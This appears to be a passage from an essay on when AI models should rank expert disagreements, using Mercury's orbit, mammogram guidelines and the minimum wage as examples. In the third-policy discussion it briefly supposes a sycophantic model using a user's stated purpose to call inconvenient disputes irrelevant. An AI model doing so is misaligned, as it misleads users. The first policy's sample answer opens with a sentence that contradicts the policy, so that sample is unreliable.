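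A ranking can help preserve the opinion it came from. Most astronomers in 1890 would probably have graded the dispute over Mercury's orbit as peripheral, because Newton's law worked almost everywhere else and an undiscovered small planet could have explained the orbit without changing the law. A model trained on their grades would have repeated that judgment to students, some of whom might then have worked on something else.

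However, the astronomers would have given a better answer if someone had asked them what would follow from each possible explanation, not just the one they expected. They would then have had to consider that the law of gravitation might be wrong. That possibility was not far-fetched, since in 1894 Asaph Hall proposed changing the exponent in Newton's law very slightly to fit Mercury's orbit. A good adviser could have said that the discrepancy was probably minor, but would be extremely important if no planet was found.

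Leaving out the ranking would not have helped the students either. Astronomers were also puzzled by irregularities in the Moon's motion, which turned out to come largely from unevenness in the Earth's rotation and did not threaten Newton's law. An unranked list would have shown them both puzzles, with no indication that either might be revolutionary. The Mercury case does show that a grade needs a date and a condition, such as "peripheral, unless the search for a planet keeps failing", and that developers should collect new grades when the condition is met.

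### When the judges have something to lose

The people who know a field best often have careers that depend on the field being right. Without being dishonest, they may call a challenge peripheral because they would rather not face it. Douglas describes how feminist scholars, from the 1980s onwards, found sexist assumptions in respected work on primates and on how sperm and eggs interact. The original researchers had generally followed the normal methods of their fields but had failed to consider other explanations, so a survey of their most important disagreements would probably have missed the problem. Virologists who assessed the laboratory-origin theory of COVID-19 were likewise judging an accusation against their own profession.

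Challengers have the opposite incentive. A scientist who wants attention or funding for a new idea has reason to call it a revolution, so a developer can't solve the problem by believing the critics. A better approach would be to ask both groups what depends on the dispute. For example, critics might argue that primatologists watched males more closely than females. A primatologist could easily dismiss this as a minor complaint about method, but asking which conclusions about the structure of primate groups relied on those observations would produce a list that other people can check.

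If the two groups still disagree, the model should say what each group thinks, for example, "Most people in the field regard this as a minor question of method, while critics say it undermines the standard account of how these groups are organised." This only works when critics have made their case in public, and no ranking system can report a challenge that nobody has thought of.

### Four policies

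A developer has to decide when and how a model should rank disagreements. Suppose one user asks, "Do doctors disagree about mammograms?" and another asks, "Should the minimum wage be raised?"

Under the first policy, the model never ranks. It might answer:

An AI system should rank disagreements. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years from the age of 40, the American College of Physicians every two years from 50, and the American College of Radiology every year from 40.

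> Supporters say a higher minimum wage would reduce poverty and is only fair. Opponents say it would eliminate jobs and raise prices. Reasonable people disagree about these trade-offs.

The best evidence for this policy comes from Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), who defend two-sided answers to political questions that depend on values in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. In their study, 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. One kind of answer gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average approval was 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. People gave about 0.75 to answers that argued only for their own side, so they approved of the balanced answers only slightly less. They strongly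 disliked 4 per cent of the balanced answers, compared with 7 per cent of the models' ordinary ones.

Stray and colleagues measured approval, not whether readers understood the issues better, and none of their answers was designed to rank the disputes. Some participants also complained of false balance. The researchers deliberately left out purely factual questions, so the study doesn't support giving the same kind of answer about mammograms. The list could lead a woman of 60 to think that doctors doubt whether she needs screening, when all three organisations recommend it. Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting every reasonable view can overload readers and create false balance.

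Under the second policy, the model ranks only when asked. It gives the same answers as before, but if the user goes on to ask which disagreement matters most, it might reply:

> The disagreement about when to start screening matters if you are in your forties. It doesn't affect whether a woman of 60 should be screened.

> Among the factual disputes, the one about jobs probably matters most. If few people would lose work, a common objection to a modest minimum wage increase becomes much weaker. But someone who thinks the government shouldn't set wages would still object.

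This is close to the restraint described in Anthropic's constitution for political topics, where Claude generally doesn't volunteer its opinions. It respects users who only want the facts, since nobody gets a ranking they didn't request. But the people who most need a ranking are the least likely to ask for one. For example, a user who thinks doctors are having a single argument about mammograms won't ask which of several arguments matters.

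Under the third policy, the model ranks disputes by how much they matter for a purpose the user has stated. Suppose the first user adds that she is 43, at average risk, and deciding whether to book an appointment. The second says she is about to vote on an increase and wants to know whether it would make low-paid workers better off.

> For you, the disagreement about starting age is the one to look into, because these organisations give different advice for women in their forties. Much of it depends on how you weigh a small chance of avoiding death from breast cancer against false alarms and unnecessary treatment.

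> For that purpose, the main question is how many workers would lose jobs or hours and how many would get a pay rise. Other voters care more about prices, or about whether the government should set wages at all.

This is the best reply to Douglas, because the user supplies the values and the model only has to identify which disputes are relevant to them. It also follows the constitution's advice to consider the goals behind a request, and British law's rule that a risk matters if it would matter to the patient. But many people don't say why they are asking, and some give a narrow purpose. In the answer about wages, only the last sentence mentioned the considerations the voter had left out. A sycophantic model could also use her purpose to justify calling every inconvenient dispute irrelevant.

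Under the fourth policy, the model ranks by default, gives its reasons and says whose judgment it is reporting.

> These organisations agree that women at average risk should have regular mammograms from 50 to 74. Their main disagreement about who should be screened concerns women in their forties. The Task Force recommends screening them, while the College of Physicians leaves the decision to each woman and her doctor.

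Economists disagree about how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate. This question is central for people who judge the policy by its effects on workers. It matters much less to people who think low pay is unjust whatever the effects, or who object on principle to the government setting wages.

Fisher and colleagues discuss a related technique called output transparency, in which a model labels the slant of its own answer so that users can allow for it. They caution that the label doesn't remove any harm the slanted content can do. The fourth policy reaches users who wouldn't know to ask, and it makes the ranking easy to audit. It also does the most damage when the ranking is wrong, because every user sees the mistake. It may also offend people on political questions. Some of Stray and colleagues' participants found it dehumanising when an answer applied cost-benefit analysis to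 a moral problem, and a ranking based only on the size of the effects would invite the same complaint.

For the mammogram question, the fourth policy seems clearly best. The ranking takes a sentence or two, anyone can check it against the published guidelines, and a woman of 60 who misunderstood the plain list might cancel an appointment she needs. To give an overall ranking for the minimum wage, a model would have to decide whether fairness matters more than employment, and it shouldn't decide that for a voter who hasn't asked. It can still tell her which disputes would matter to which voters, as the last sample answer does, and rank them for her if she explains what she cares about.
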